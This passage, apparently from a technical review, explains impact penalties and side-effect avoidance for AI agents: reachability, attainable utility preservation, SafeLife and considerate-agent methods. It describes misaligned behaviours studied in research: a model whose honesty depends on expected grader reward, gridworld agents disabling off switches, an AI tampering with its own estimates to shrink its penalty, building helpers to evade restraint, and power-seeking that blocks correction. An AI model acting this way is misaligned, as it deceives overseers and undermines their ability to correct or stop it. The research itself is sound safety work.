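| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Among the versions that expected a reward for honesty, the late one broke its promise less often, so an observer who saw only those versions would have found it more trustworthy. But the comparison shows that the late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it believed the grader would reward. The early and late versions differed similarly in a task where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

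Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They think this model had not learned its aim well, and point out that the original model already favoured the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes small gaps hard to interpret. They also can't rule out that the documents made one party more persuasive for some unrelated reason.

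### Harm that experiments miss or cause

None of these experiments can detect harm that nobody measures, such as the time that people in the warehouse lose by stepping aside.

*Spillover* occurs when the policy in one group affects the other group. Suppose two gardens share 24 units of water and normally take 12 each, and each unit adds a point of plant health. A new controller in one garden takes 16 units, leaving 8 for the other. In the trial, the new controller appears 8 points better, even though total plant health has not changed. Designers can avoid this by assigning policies to whole sites that share nothing. But runs at the same site tend to have similar results, so the trial needs more runs than the formula gives.

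A trial, like a log, can also end before the harm appears. If the designer switched between two drain-cleaning products each week, a pipe failure nine months later could be due to either. A longer trial would help, though further training may have replaced the policy by the time the results arrive.

A trial can also hurt bystanders who never agreed to take part. If the new policy raises the harm rate from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent in the trial of 23,500 runs per group, about 47 of its runs will cause harm, compared with about 24 under the old policy. The designer can start with a few runs and stop early if harm appears, as the arrhythmia investigators did, but this doesn't help if a single failure would be catastrophic.

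Experiments are also expensive. To study coding styles, Højmark and colleagues had to train 36 separate models for each saved version of o3.

Simulation avoids the danger and much of the cost. A designer can run both policies from the same starting point with the same random events, which makes differences in their effects easier to detect. But a simulation can reveal only the effects that its builders included. For example, if the staff in a simulated office are programmed to always wash their cups, the simulation can't show whether a robot would change that habit.

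*Sensitivity analysis* calculates how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose each group of 23,500 runs has 24 recorded harms, but the designer doesn't know what happened in 235 (1 per cent) of the runs under the new policy. If 24 of those runs caused harm, the new policy's harm rate would be double the recorded one. To rule out a doubling, the designer needs good reason to believe that fewer than about one in ten of the missing runs caused harm. The calculation can't supply that reason, but it shows how important it is to follow up the missing runs.

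## How does a penalty on changing the environment work?

With an *impact penalty*, a designer tries to discourage even harms that nobody has thought to list or measure, by making change itself costly. The designer chooses a baseline to compare the world with, and subtracts from the reward an amount that grows as the agent moves the world away from that baseline:

$$\text{total reward}=\text{task reward}-\text{weight}\times\text{deviation from the baseline}.$$

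Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans explain in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* why penalising changes to the environment might work. People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a penalty for large changes is a rough substitute for listing everything the agent should leave alone.

A penalty is more flexible than a ban. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) that an agent forbidden to do anything irreversible could never make an omelette. With a penalty of the right size, the agent would still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty, but it wouldn't break a vase to save a few seconds.

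### Low-impact AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, were concerned with very powerful systems that have simple goals. An AI told to filter spam could succeed by shutting down the internet. They propose giving it the utility function

$$U=u-\mu R,$$

where u measures success at the task, R measures impact and μ is the weight. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that no success at the task can make up for an enormous impact.

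Their baseline is the world in which the AI was never turned on. To make that a real possibility, they imagine sending the "on" signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X the event that it doesn't. R compares the probabilities of future events given X with their probabilities given ¬X.

Armstrong and Levinstein use probabilities because even a trivial action can have large consequences. Suppose the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, which changes his vote and decides a close election. They do not want to count this as a high impact. Nobody could have predicted it, so each candidate's chance of winning was about the same with or without the AI.

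They suggest describing the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Nobody has to measure these quantities, because the AI only estimates how its actions would affect them. An AI that began taking over the world would probably disturb many of them. If V is a complete set of values for all the quantities, one possible measure of impact is

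$$R=\max_V\left|P(V\mid X)-P(V\mid\neg X)\right|.$$

This measure can be close to zero even after a large change. Suppose the world consists of 100 independent yes-or-no quantities, each with a 50 per cent chance of "yes", and the AI raises each of those chances to 90 per cent. Even the most likely combination then has a probability of only about 0.003 per cent, so R is about 0.00003. Comparing the quantities one at a time would give a difference of 0.4 for each. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of their measure might also work.

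An AI with a low enough impact may also be useless. It would not deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, because saving the planet is an enormous change. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest splitting the job between two AIs, each of which works out one of the two coordinates for aiming a laser. Each has to keep its impact low only if the other is off. The laser would then miss, so giving the correct coordinate would change little. When both are on, the laser hits the asteroid. The arrangement fails if either AI can detect that the other is on.

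### Three baselines and the behaviour they encourage

A designer might prefer to compare the world with a good outcome, such as one with no cancer and no terrible side effects. The post *low impact versus low side effects* explains that the AI may be unable to reach such a world, and will then trade off different ways of falling short of it. For example, taking control of everyone's brains might bring most of the measured quantities closer to the target. The world in which the AI does nothing is a clearer standard, though there are several ways to define it.

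Krakovna and colleagues give the agent, at each step, a reward of

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

where s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation from it and β is the weight. They built small *gridworlds*, in which an agent moves between squares, to find out how the baseline affects behaviour.

The *starting-state baseline* is the state of the world when the agent began. It works well if only the agent changes the environment. Otherwise it can lead to *interference*, in which the agent stops changes that it did not cause. In the Sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who will eat it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and can get there just as quickly whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt. Nobody can restore the sushi once the customer has eaten it, so a penalty for making the starting state impossible to restore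 encourages the agent to push the dish off the belt before it reaches the customer.

The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start. With this baseline, the agent has no reason to stop a customer from eating sushi that the customer would have eaten anyway. But the baseline can lead to *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes the benefits of its own task. In the Vase gridworld, a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase deviates from the baseline and can incur a penalty at every later step. The agent can end the penalties and keep the 50 points by putting the vase back on the belt.

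The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on only its latest step. The agent incurs one penalty for taking the vase off the belt, at the same time as it receives the reward. After that, the vase stays off the belt if the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

### Measuring deviation by what remains reachable

A deviation measure has to say how far apart two states are. Krakovna and colleagues base theirs on *reachability*, which depends on how quickly the agent could get from state x to state y:

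$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right].$$

Here R stands for reachability, and N is the number of steps that policy π takes to reach y. If γ_r is 1, reachability is the highest probability, under any policy, of ever reaching y. If γ_r is below 1, reachability falls as the number of steps grows, so with γ_r at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90.

*Unreachability* measures how hard it is to return to the baseline state:

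$$d_{UR}(s_t;s'_t)=1-R(s_t;s'_t).$$

*Relative reachability* measures how much harder it has become, on average, to reach every possible state:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\left(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\right).$$

Suppose a room contains three vases, and its four possible states are 3, 2, 1 and 0 intact vases. A robot can break vases but not mend them. The baseline has all three intact, and γ_r is 1.

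| Intact vases | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |

The unreachability penalty is at its maximum once the first vase breaks, so it gives the robot no reason to avoid breaking the other two. The relative reachability penalty rises by a quarter with each vase that breaks.

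### Which penalties passed the tests

In a third gridworld, called Box, a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and could later move it back. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box.

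The table shows which combinations led to the desired behaviour in each gridworld.

| Baseline | Deviation measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass only if γ_r = 1 | Fail |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | Pass | Pass only if γ_r = 1 | Pass |
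| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The value of γ_r matters in Vase because the agent can still break a vase it has saved. With γ_r at 1, every state therefore remains fully reachable, so there is no penalty. With γ_r at 0.99, the states with a broken vase are slightly harder to reach than in the baseline, where the vase has already broken, and this creates a penalty. Unreachability passes Sushi with the starting-state baseline, but this is less reassuring because the agent can't restore the starting state whatever it does. The penalty is therefore always at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's choices.

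These results are better evidence about faults in penalties than about how well penalties prevent harm. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.8 out of 1 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, so the failures there came from the penalties. The agent caused damage by default only in Box. Krakovna and colleagues also chose β separately for each penalty and gridworld by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, but a designer who could calculate that score would have little need for a penalty.

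### Penalties that depend only on the final state

A robot may have to disturb something temporarily, such as a chair in its way. If it is penalised for every step the chair is out of place, it receives a larger total penalty for working slowly and carefully. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, propose *distance-impact penalties*, which use a measure of the distance between states. They prove that the size of the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment.

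A simple sum shows how this is possible even when the agent pays at every step. Let d_t be the distance from the starting state after t steps, and let the agent pay the change in distance, d_{t+1} − d_t. Every intermediate distance then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so over T steps

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(d_{t+1}-d_t)=d_T-d_0=d_T.$$

A robot that moves a chair 3 metres loses 3 points. If it puts the chair back, it regains the 3 points, so its net penalty is zero.

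With a discount factor γ, the penalty at each step has to be γd_{t+1} − d_t for the terms to cancel, and the discounted total is γᵀd_T. *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same formula with distance to a goal, to guide an agent towards it without changing which policy is best. A penalty, however, is meant to change which policy is best. If a task never ends and distances have an upper limit, γᵀd_T shrinks to zero and the penalty has no effect on the best policy. For the penalty to work, the task therefore has to end and the final distance has to count. Even then, the agent can reduce the penalty by finishing later.

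Griffin and colleagues report that their penalties prevented side effects in a range of gridworlds while letting the agent complete its task. But a penalty on the final state does not cover temporary harm. A robot that floods a cellar and pumps it dry before the episode ends receives no penalty, even if someone needed the cellar in the meantime.

### Delayed effects and necessary repairs

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a moving belt and the vase breaks two steps later. When the agent lets go, the vase is still intact. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on its latest step, so the vase is broken in the baseline too.

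Krakovna and colleagues respond with *inaction rollouts*. They simulate the future from the current state and from the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing in both, and compare the two sequences. The vase breaks in only one of them, so the agent is penalised for putting it on the belt. The comparison gives less weight to later steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty for breaking the vase two steps later is 0.9², or 81 per cent, of the penalty for breaking it at once. The penalty keeps shrinking with delay, so the corrosive drain cleaner would incur almost none for pipes that fail nine months later, even if the simulation predicted the failure.

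Rollouts can also penalise an agent for harm that it is about to prevent. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Since the agent does nothing further in the rollout, it is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door behind it doesn't cancel the penalty, so the agent has no incentive to do so. Similarly, an agent that jumps can't prepare for its landing during the rollout. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the rollout could instead follow the agent's current policy.

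The door example also shows that some offsetting is desirable. An agent should close a door it opened on the way to its task, but should not put a rescued vase back on the belt. One proposal uses the ordinary inaction baseline, which encourages both actions, and keeps rewarding the agent while the task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues object that this reward could also outweigh the penalty for real harm and would give the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Some tasks also have no clear point of completion.

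Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph instead. The agent would not undo the consequences of reaching its goal, but could undo its other effects. This requires a correct graph and a task with a definite goal. They leave tasks without a definite goal as an open problem.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

If an agent driving a car on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash. With doing nothing as the baseline, the agent could spill coffee over the seats without penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A Future of Life Institute post on relative reachability (2018) adds that doing nothing is not always an available or meaningful action.

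A designer can replace inaction with a safe default, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues note that such a default is hard to define for every task, and Lindner and colleagues say that designing one with expert knowledge takes time and is not always possible. The approach therefore suits a cleaning robot, which can usually stop without causing harm, better than a machine that needs continuous control.

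The designer must also decide whether the penalty should count people's reactions to the agent. In the discussion of the post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, one participant warns that ignoring these reactions would encourage the agent to achieve its effects by manipulating people. In the office example, a penalty that ignored these reactions would miss the harm done by the cup-clearing robot, whose only lasting effect is on the staff's habits.

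### Harmless change and beneficial change

A measure of how much has changed doesn't show whether the change is bad. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that controls a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one process releases 10 tonnes of oxygen and another releases 4 tonnes of poison, and both make the same amount of product. The AI would choose the poison because the penalty is smaller. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because the AI would shut the plant down if the weight were high and still choose the poison if it were low. If the AI found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that as well.

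Relative reachability avoids part of this problem because it ignores increases in what the agent can reach. But in another gridworld, where an off switch would end the episode before the agent reached its goal, an agent with this penalty and the inaction baseline disabled the switch. The agent left the switch alone when the penalty covered any difference in reachability, but penalising every difference also makes it harder for the agent to make improvements.

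Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. This could distinguish oxygen from poison, but it brings back the original difficulty of specifying what matters. In *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, Barnett (2019) quotes a more general form of this objection from the researcher Rohin Shah. Shah thinks it is hard for a measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan, and still let the AI do something useful.

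### Choosing the weight

A cautious designer might start with a very high weight, so that the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the range between inaction and danger may be tiny. In the following example, an agent has three options:

| Option | Task reward | Impact | Total at weight 4 | Total at weight 3.2 | Total at weight 2 |
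|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work carefully | 7 | 2 | −1 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Work recklessly | 10 | 3 | −2 | 0.4 | 4 |

The agent works carefully only if the weight is between 3 and 3.5. A designer who lowered it from 3.6 to 2.9 in one step would go straight from an idle agent to a reckless one. If careful work earned 5 points instead of 7, no weight would make it the best option, so smaller steps would not help and the designer would need a different measure of impact.

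Experiments in SafeLife, the suite of grids with living cells, also show a trade-off. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports that impact penalties during training almost always reduced task performance, and that no single penalty weight was clearly best. In one difficult task, even fairly mild penalties almost completely stopped the agent from finding the exit, without making it any safer.

*RLVP* (2026) finds a similar problem with narrower penalties, which apply only to specific actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command. If every attempt at a task fails, the penalty may be the only signal left to learn from, and the easiest way to reduce it is to stop acting. *RLVP* therefore recommends keeping the reward for success as the main signal and never penalising a mere lack of progress. These rules make training more reliable, but the designer has to list the bad actions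 in advance, which impact penalties were meant to make unnecessary.

### Predicting what would have happened otherwise

Relative reachability takes a lot of computation because it involves every pair of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) notes that the time a naive calculation takes grows with the square of the number of states. A room described by only 40 yes-or-no features has about a trillion states and about a trillion trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative sample of states, though the penalty might then miss damage that affects only states outside the sample.

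A simpler approach would be to require that the agent can always return to the starting state. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* proves that this limits the possible loss of true reward, even if nobody knows the true reward, because the agent could go back and pursue it from there. But this requirement would rule out many useful tasks that involve something irreversible, such as breaking eggs.

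Both inaction baselines also require a model of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator, which no one has for an office or a town. Griffin and colleagues say that their penalties work with *model-free* algorithms, which learn without predicting what the environment will do next. If the penalty measures distance from the starting state, the agent doesn't need to predict what would have happened without it, but it may be penalised for changes that other people make, which again encourages interference.

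A correlational test doesn't supply this model, and a model fitted to the same log can have the same errors. In the warehouse, people took more care when the robots were busier, which hid the robots' effect on collisions. A model that predicts collisions from activity alone would therefore predict no change if the robots stopped, and the robots would receive no penalty for collisions. It would predict the same after the robots learned to run quietly, even though people would no longer be taking extra care. To set the penalty correctly, the designer needs to know how people respond to the robots' noise, and an experiment with the loudspeakers could help establish that.

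Better prediction can create a different problem in a chaotic environment, where even a small movement may eventually change the weather. If the penalty compares two exact futures, an agent that predicts them well will expect a large penalty for almost every action. Lindner and colleagues recommend returning to Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities, averaged over all the disturbances that the agent doesn't cause. They knew of no working penalty that did this when they wrote.

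Armstrong and Levinstein's own proposal has another weakness, because the AI calculates the penalty from its own probability estimates. If it modified the part of itself that makes those estimates, it could lower the penalty without reducing its impact.

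## Can preserving future options stand in for avoiding harm?

An agent that breaks a vase can no longer do anything that needs the vase. Relative reachability measures this kind of loss by counting the states an agent has made unreachable, but it treats all states alike and has to consider every pair of them. An approach that needs less computation is to pick a few goals, which may have nothing to do with the task, and measure how well the agent could still pursue them. If those goals stay attainable, the goals people care about may too.

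### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a repeated process in which the designer writes a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designer sees what went wrong and writes a better one. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, it does little damage, because the designer can correct it the next day. But if it breaks expensive machinery, the correction comes too late. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the right reward until the designer has written it.

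Since nobody knows the right reward yet, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) uses substitutes. The designer chooses some *auxiliary rewards*, often at random. For each auxiliary reward Rᵢ, the *Q-value* Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted return the agent would get by taking action a in state s and then pursuing Rᵢ as well as possible. AUP compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

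Here R is the task reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. Dividing by the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose a room is three squares wide and three deep, with the agent in the middle of the top row and a crate in the centre. The agent can push the crate but not pull it. One auxiliary goal is for the agent to reach the bottom right corner, and the other is to get the crate to the middle of the right-hand column. A goal that needs n more steps after the current action has a value of 0.9ⁿ.

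| Action | Value of corner goal | Value of crate goal | Total change | Penalty at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.729 (3 steps) | 0.729 (3 steps) | 0 | 0 |
| Step left | 0.656 (4 steps) | 0.810 (2 steps) | 0.154 | 0.11 |
| Push the crate down | 0.810 (2 steps) | 0 (never) | 0.810 | 0.56 |

Pushing the crate down leaves it against the bottom wall, where the agent can't get below it to push it back up. Stepping left is reversible, but it still incurs a small penalty because it moves the agent closer to one goal and further from the other. A discount factor closer to 1 almost removes this penalty for moving around. With a discount factor of 0.996, which worked best in one of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the penalty for stepping left is 0.004, while the penalty for pushing the crate is still about 0.5.

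The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses because penalising only losses, as relative reachability does, would not discourage the agent from disabling its off switch.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. AUP with the stepwise inaction baseline and a model for predicting delayed effects passed all five tests. Relative reachability with the ordinary inaction baseline failed the tests with the switch and the vase. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass with AUP's baseline and a penalty on gains, so these results are stronger evidence for the importance of those two choices than for using goals instead of states.

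A version of AUP that learned without a model disabled the switch unless the penalty weight λ was above 1. With λ that high, the agent never completed a task that ended the episode, because ending the episode makes every auxiliary goal unattainable. The resulting penalty is λ, which is more than the 1 point for finishing.

### The SafeLife experiments

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* applies AUP to SafeLife, whose grids of living cells have billions of possible states. In three of the four tasks, the agent earned reward for maintaining grey cells in marked places, and in the fourth for removing red cells. The side-effect score again measured disturbance to green cells.

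In worlds this large, an agent would need too much experience to learn to pursue a reward drawn at random for every state. The agent therefore began by moving at random for 100,000 steps, while a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue it, then usually trained on the task with the penalty for 3.9 million steps while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. Because the network learned the auxiliary reward from the agent's surroundings, the reward is less arbitrary than the paper suggests by calling it randomly generated.

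The table compares AUP with the same training algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Grey cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Grey cells, yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Grey cells, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |

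AUP was weakest at preventing side effects in the last two tasks, where a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state prevented more damage but also reduced task reward. The simple penalty had an advantage in worlds where little changes by itself, because it almost directly measured the side-effect score. When yellow cells kept appearing at random, the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward. DQN, another standard algorithm without a penalty, also did very badly there.

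The paper also tested an auxiliary reward closer to random, a fixed random weighting of the blurred image. This reward helped only slightly or not at all in three of the tasks. For the task with yellow cells, the paper describes the reward's performance as extremely poor in one place and good in another, so it is unclear how well it worked there.

The size of the benefit also varied. In a separate set of runs on the easiest task, AUP with its default settings caused just over half the side effects that PPO did, rather than 28 per cent. The results depended on which worlds the agent trained in, and side effects tended to increase with the number of worlds. However, even AUP's worst settings caused fewer side effects than PPO for each number of worlds tested. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

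*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ while the agent is working. It allows any scoring function in place of AUP's Q-values and offers a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Such a guarantee covers only outcomes that someone has defined as undesirable and can detect.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They therefore reward the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach a particular state. Before the current task ends, the extra reward at each step is

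$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta(1-\gamma)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i(s),$$

where F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do it from state s, and β is the weight given to future tasks. The factor 1 − γ is the chance that the current task stops at this step. When the task does end, the factor is 1.

Like the starting-state baseline, this reward can encourage interference, because taking away a customer's sushi keeps every future task involving the sushi possible. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by simulating a second agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only if both agents could complete it, and the slower one determines how much. If the environment has no randomness, and the real agent needs n steps and the simulated one n′, the task is worth

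$$V_i=\gamma^{\max(n,n')}.$$

Suppose γ is 0.9 and either agent could put flowers in a vase in two steps. This future task is worth 0.81, but nothing if the real agent breaks the vase. In the simulation where the agent did nothing, a customer has already eaten the sushi, so the future task of delivering it is worth nothing and the real agent gains nothing by taking it.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that, without randomness, no policy earns more of this extra reward than the baseline policy. The agent therefore has no reason to depart from the baseline except to do its task. Randomness makes the comparison with the baseline harder. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase on 10 per cent of visits. The agent should not interfere on those visits, but it should not break the vase itself on the others. The simulation would therefore have to match what the visitor was going to do on each visit, and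 it is unclear how to arrange that in the real world.

In small gridworlds, calculating the reward exactly prevented both side effects and interference. In a larger puzzle with three boxes and three coins, the exact calculation ran out of memory. When a neural network approximated the reward instead, there were an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 without the extra reward. The approximation also worked less reliably in the smaller worlds. In the sushi world, though, adding the baseline reduced the average number of interferences per episode from 0.64 to 0.05.

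Krakovna and colleagues set β to the highest value that still let the agent complete its task or, when they used the approximation, earn at least 90 per cent of the full task reward. A designer can choose β this way without knowing the true reward. Without randomness, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so its main contribution is to explain why lost options should matter.

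### Learning the objective later

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) give a more formal explanation in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. In their model, the agent has only a probability distribution over possible rewards until a person tells it the true one. They compare the agent to a driver without a passenger who waits within easy reach of many likely customers.

If the person has a probability p of revealing the true reward at each step, the best policy until then is the one that maximises

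$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)]+p\,\mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s)]$$

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The first term is the expected reward now. In the second, V*_R(s) is the best return the agent could get from state s if it learned that the true reward was R.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent must wait in one of two states until it learns the true reward. In an intact workshop, it expects a reward of 1 per step while waiting and a best return of 40 afterwards. In a wrecked workshop, it expects a reward of 2 per step while waiting and a best return of 20 afterwards.

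| Chance of learning the true reward at each step | Intact workshop, R′ | Wrecked workshop, R′ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| 1% | 1.39 | 2.18 |

The intact workshop is better if p is above about 4.8 per cent. The sooner the agent expects a correction, the more it should sacrifice now to keep its options open. This gives designers some guidance on how large a penalty should be, although Turner and colleagues have not shown that AUP itself solves the problem in their model.

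The model needs a probability distribution over the rewards people might want, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge is hard to specify. For example, if none of the possible rewards gives any value to the garden's vegetables, the formula gives the agent no direct reason to keep them alive. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent that preserves its own power might stop people from correcting it. They exclude this danger from their model by assuming that the agent's actions do not affect when the correction happens.

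Turner and colleagues tested AUP in two of the earlier gridworlds by revealing the true objective after ten steps. In the world with the crate, AUP did better than an ordinary agent on 78 per cent of 1,000 randomly drawn objectives. In the world with the person, it did better on only 49 per cent, and they do not know why the results differed. In both worlds, AUP did much better than the ordinary agent when the true objective rewarded the task and penalised the side effect. When they reversed that objective, so that the side effect was desirable, AUP did only slightly worse.

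### Other people's options

An agent can keep all its own options while taking away someone else's. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues demonstrate this in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, using a simulated kitchen where a second cook works after the agent. In one case, the agent prepares food containing peanuts. A one-step clean-up would let the agent cook there again, but the next cook is allergic and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps.

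They compared an ordinary reward, an extra reward for the agent's own future tasks, and an extra reward for the next cook's expected return. Each table entry gives the agent's extra steps, then the next cook's.

| Extra reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible |
| Agent's own future tasks | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 |
| Next cook's return | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |

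In the salad case, someone has to close the fridge, and both extra rewards led the agent to close it. In the salt case, a tall agent that considered only its own future tasks put the salt on a high shelf, so a shorter cook needed an extra step. This comparison used a simplified version of the future-tasks method, without the simulated second agent. The full version would have the same problem, because it is also based only on what the agent itself can do.

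The remedy is to add other people's expected return to the agent's reward when it finishes. If s′ is the final state, the reward for the last step is

$$\alpha_1 r+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_V P(V)\,V(s').$$

Here r is the agent's own reward. Each V describes how well somebody could do from the final state, and P(V) is its probability. The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's return and other people's return count. In terms of separability, the formula puts an estimate of part of the wider system's value directly into the reward.

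Even a small weight on other people can prevent a large loss. In an experiment from Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, two agents work at the same time and share the only key to a factory:

| Weight on the second agent, with α₁ = 1 | First agent's return | Second agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 |
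| Above 1 | −33 | −25 |

With a weight near zero, the first agent leaves with the key. Returning it would lose the first agent 1 point and spare the second a loss of 90, so a weight just above 1/90 is enough to make the first agent return it. With a weight above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which only swaps their returns.

Deciding whom to favour is harder when people's interests conflict. In another example, an agent gives a garden's owner ten times as much weight as itself. It loses 50 points by building a fence to keep people off the garden, and the fence forces someone else to take a longer route. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that different people's rewards may be on very different scales, and that they have not worked out how to learn realistic value functions for other people. An agent might also avoid finishing its task so that it never receives the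 penalty for harm to others.

Their method also assumes that other people follow fixed policies, so it would miss the cup-clearing robot's effect on the staff.

The later version of *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) adds a method that doesn't require a value function for every person. It rewards the agent for leaving the world in a state where other people can still start the tasks they are able to do. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines side effects by their effect on what other agents can do. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the approach to some effects on what people know or believe. For example, moving a tool can cause trouble if its owner still believes it is in the old place, even if the owner could easily reach it in the new place.

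### Avoiding the penalty with a helper

Stuart Armstrong has objected that an agent could avoid AUP's penalty by building a helper. The penalty measures only what the agent itself can achieve, so the helper could pursue the task without restraint while keeping that the same as if the agent had done nothing. Suppose building the helper incurs a single penalty of 5 points and the helper then earns the agent 1 extra point per step for 100 steps. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains 95 points, however much damage the helper does.

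One reply is that building a powerful helper should incur a large penalty, because it greatly increases what the agent could achieve. But this holds only if the agent can direct the helper towards the auxiliary goals. If the helper ignores all later instructions, or the agent restricts its own abilities first, the measured increase could be small.

Another reply is to count the helper's abilities as the agent's own. The designer then needs a rule for what counts as a helper. A robot that the agent built clearly qualifies, but a person the agent persuaded to help is a less clear case. The agents in the SafeLife and gridworld tests could not build helpers, so those tests provide little evidence about how serious the problem is.

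### Are attainable goals a reliable proxy?

AUP also relies on a correlation, between the best returns available under many different rewards. If these returns are correlated, preserving the agent's ability to pursue random goals should usually preserve its ability to pursue the right one. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to stop the agent from wedging the crate in the corner. Turner and colleagues count this as evidence of the correlation, since none of the five was likely to resemble a rule against wedging the crate.

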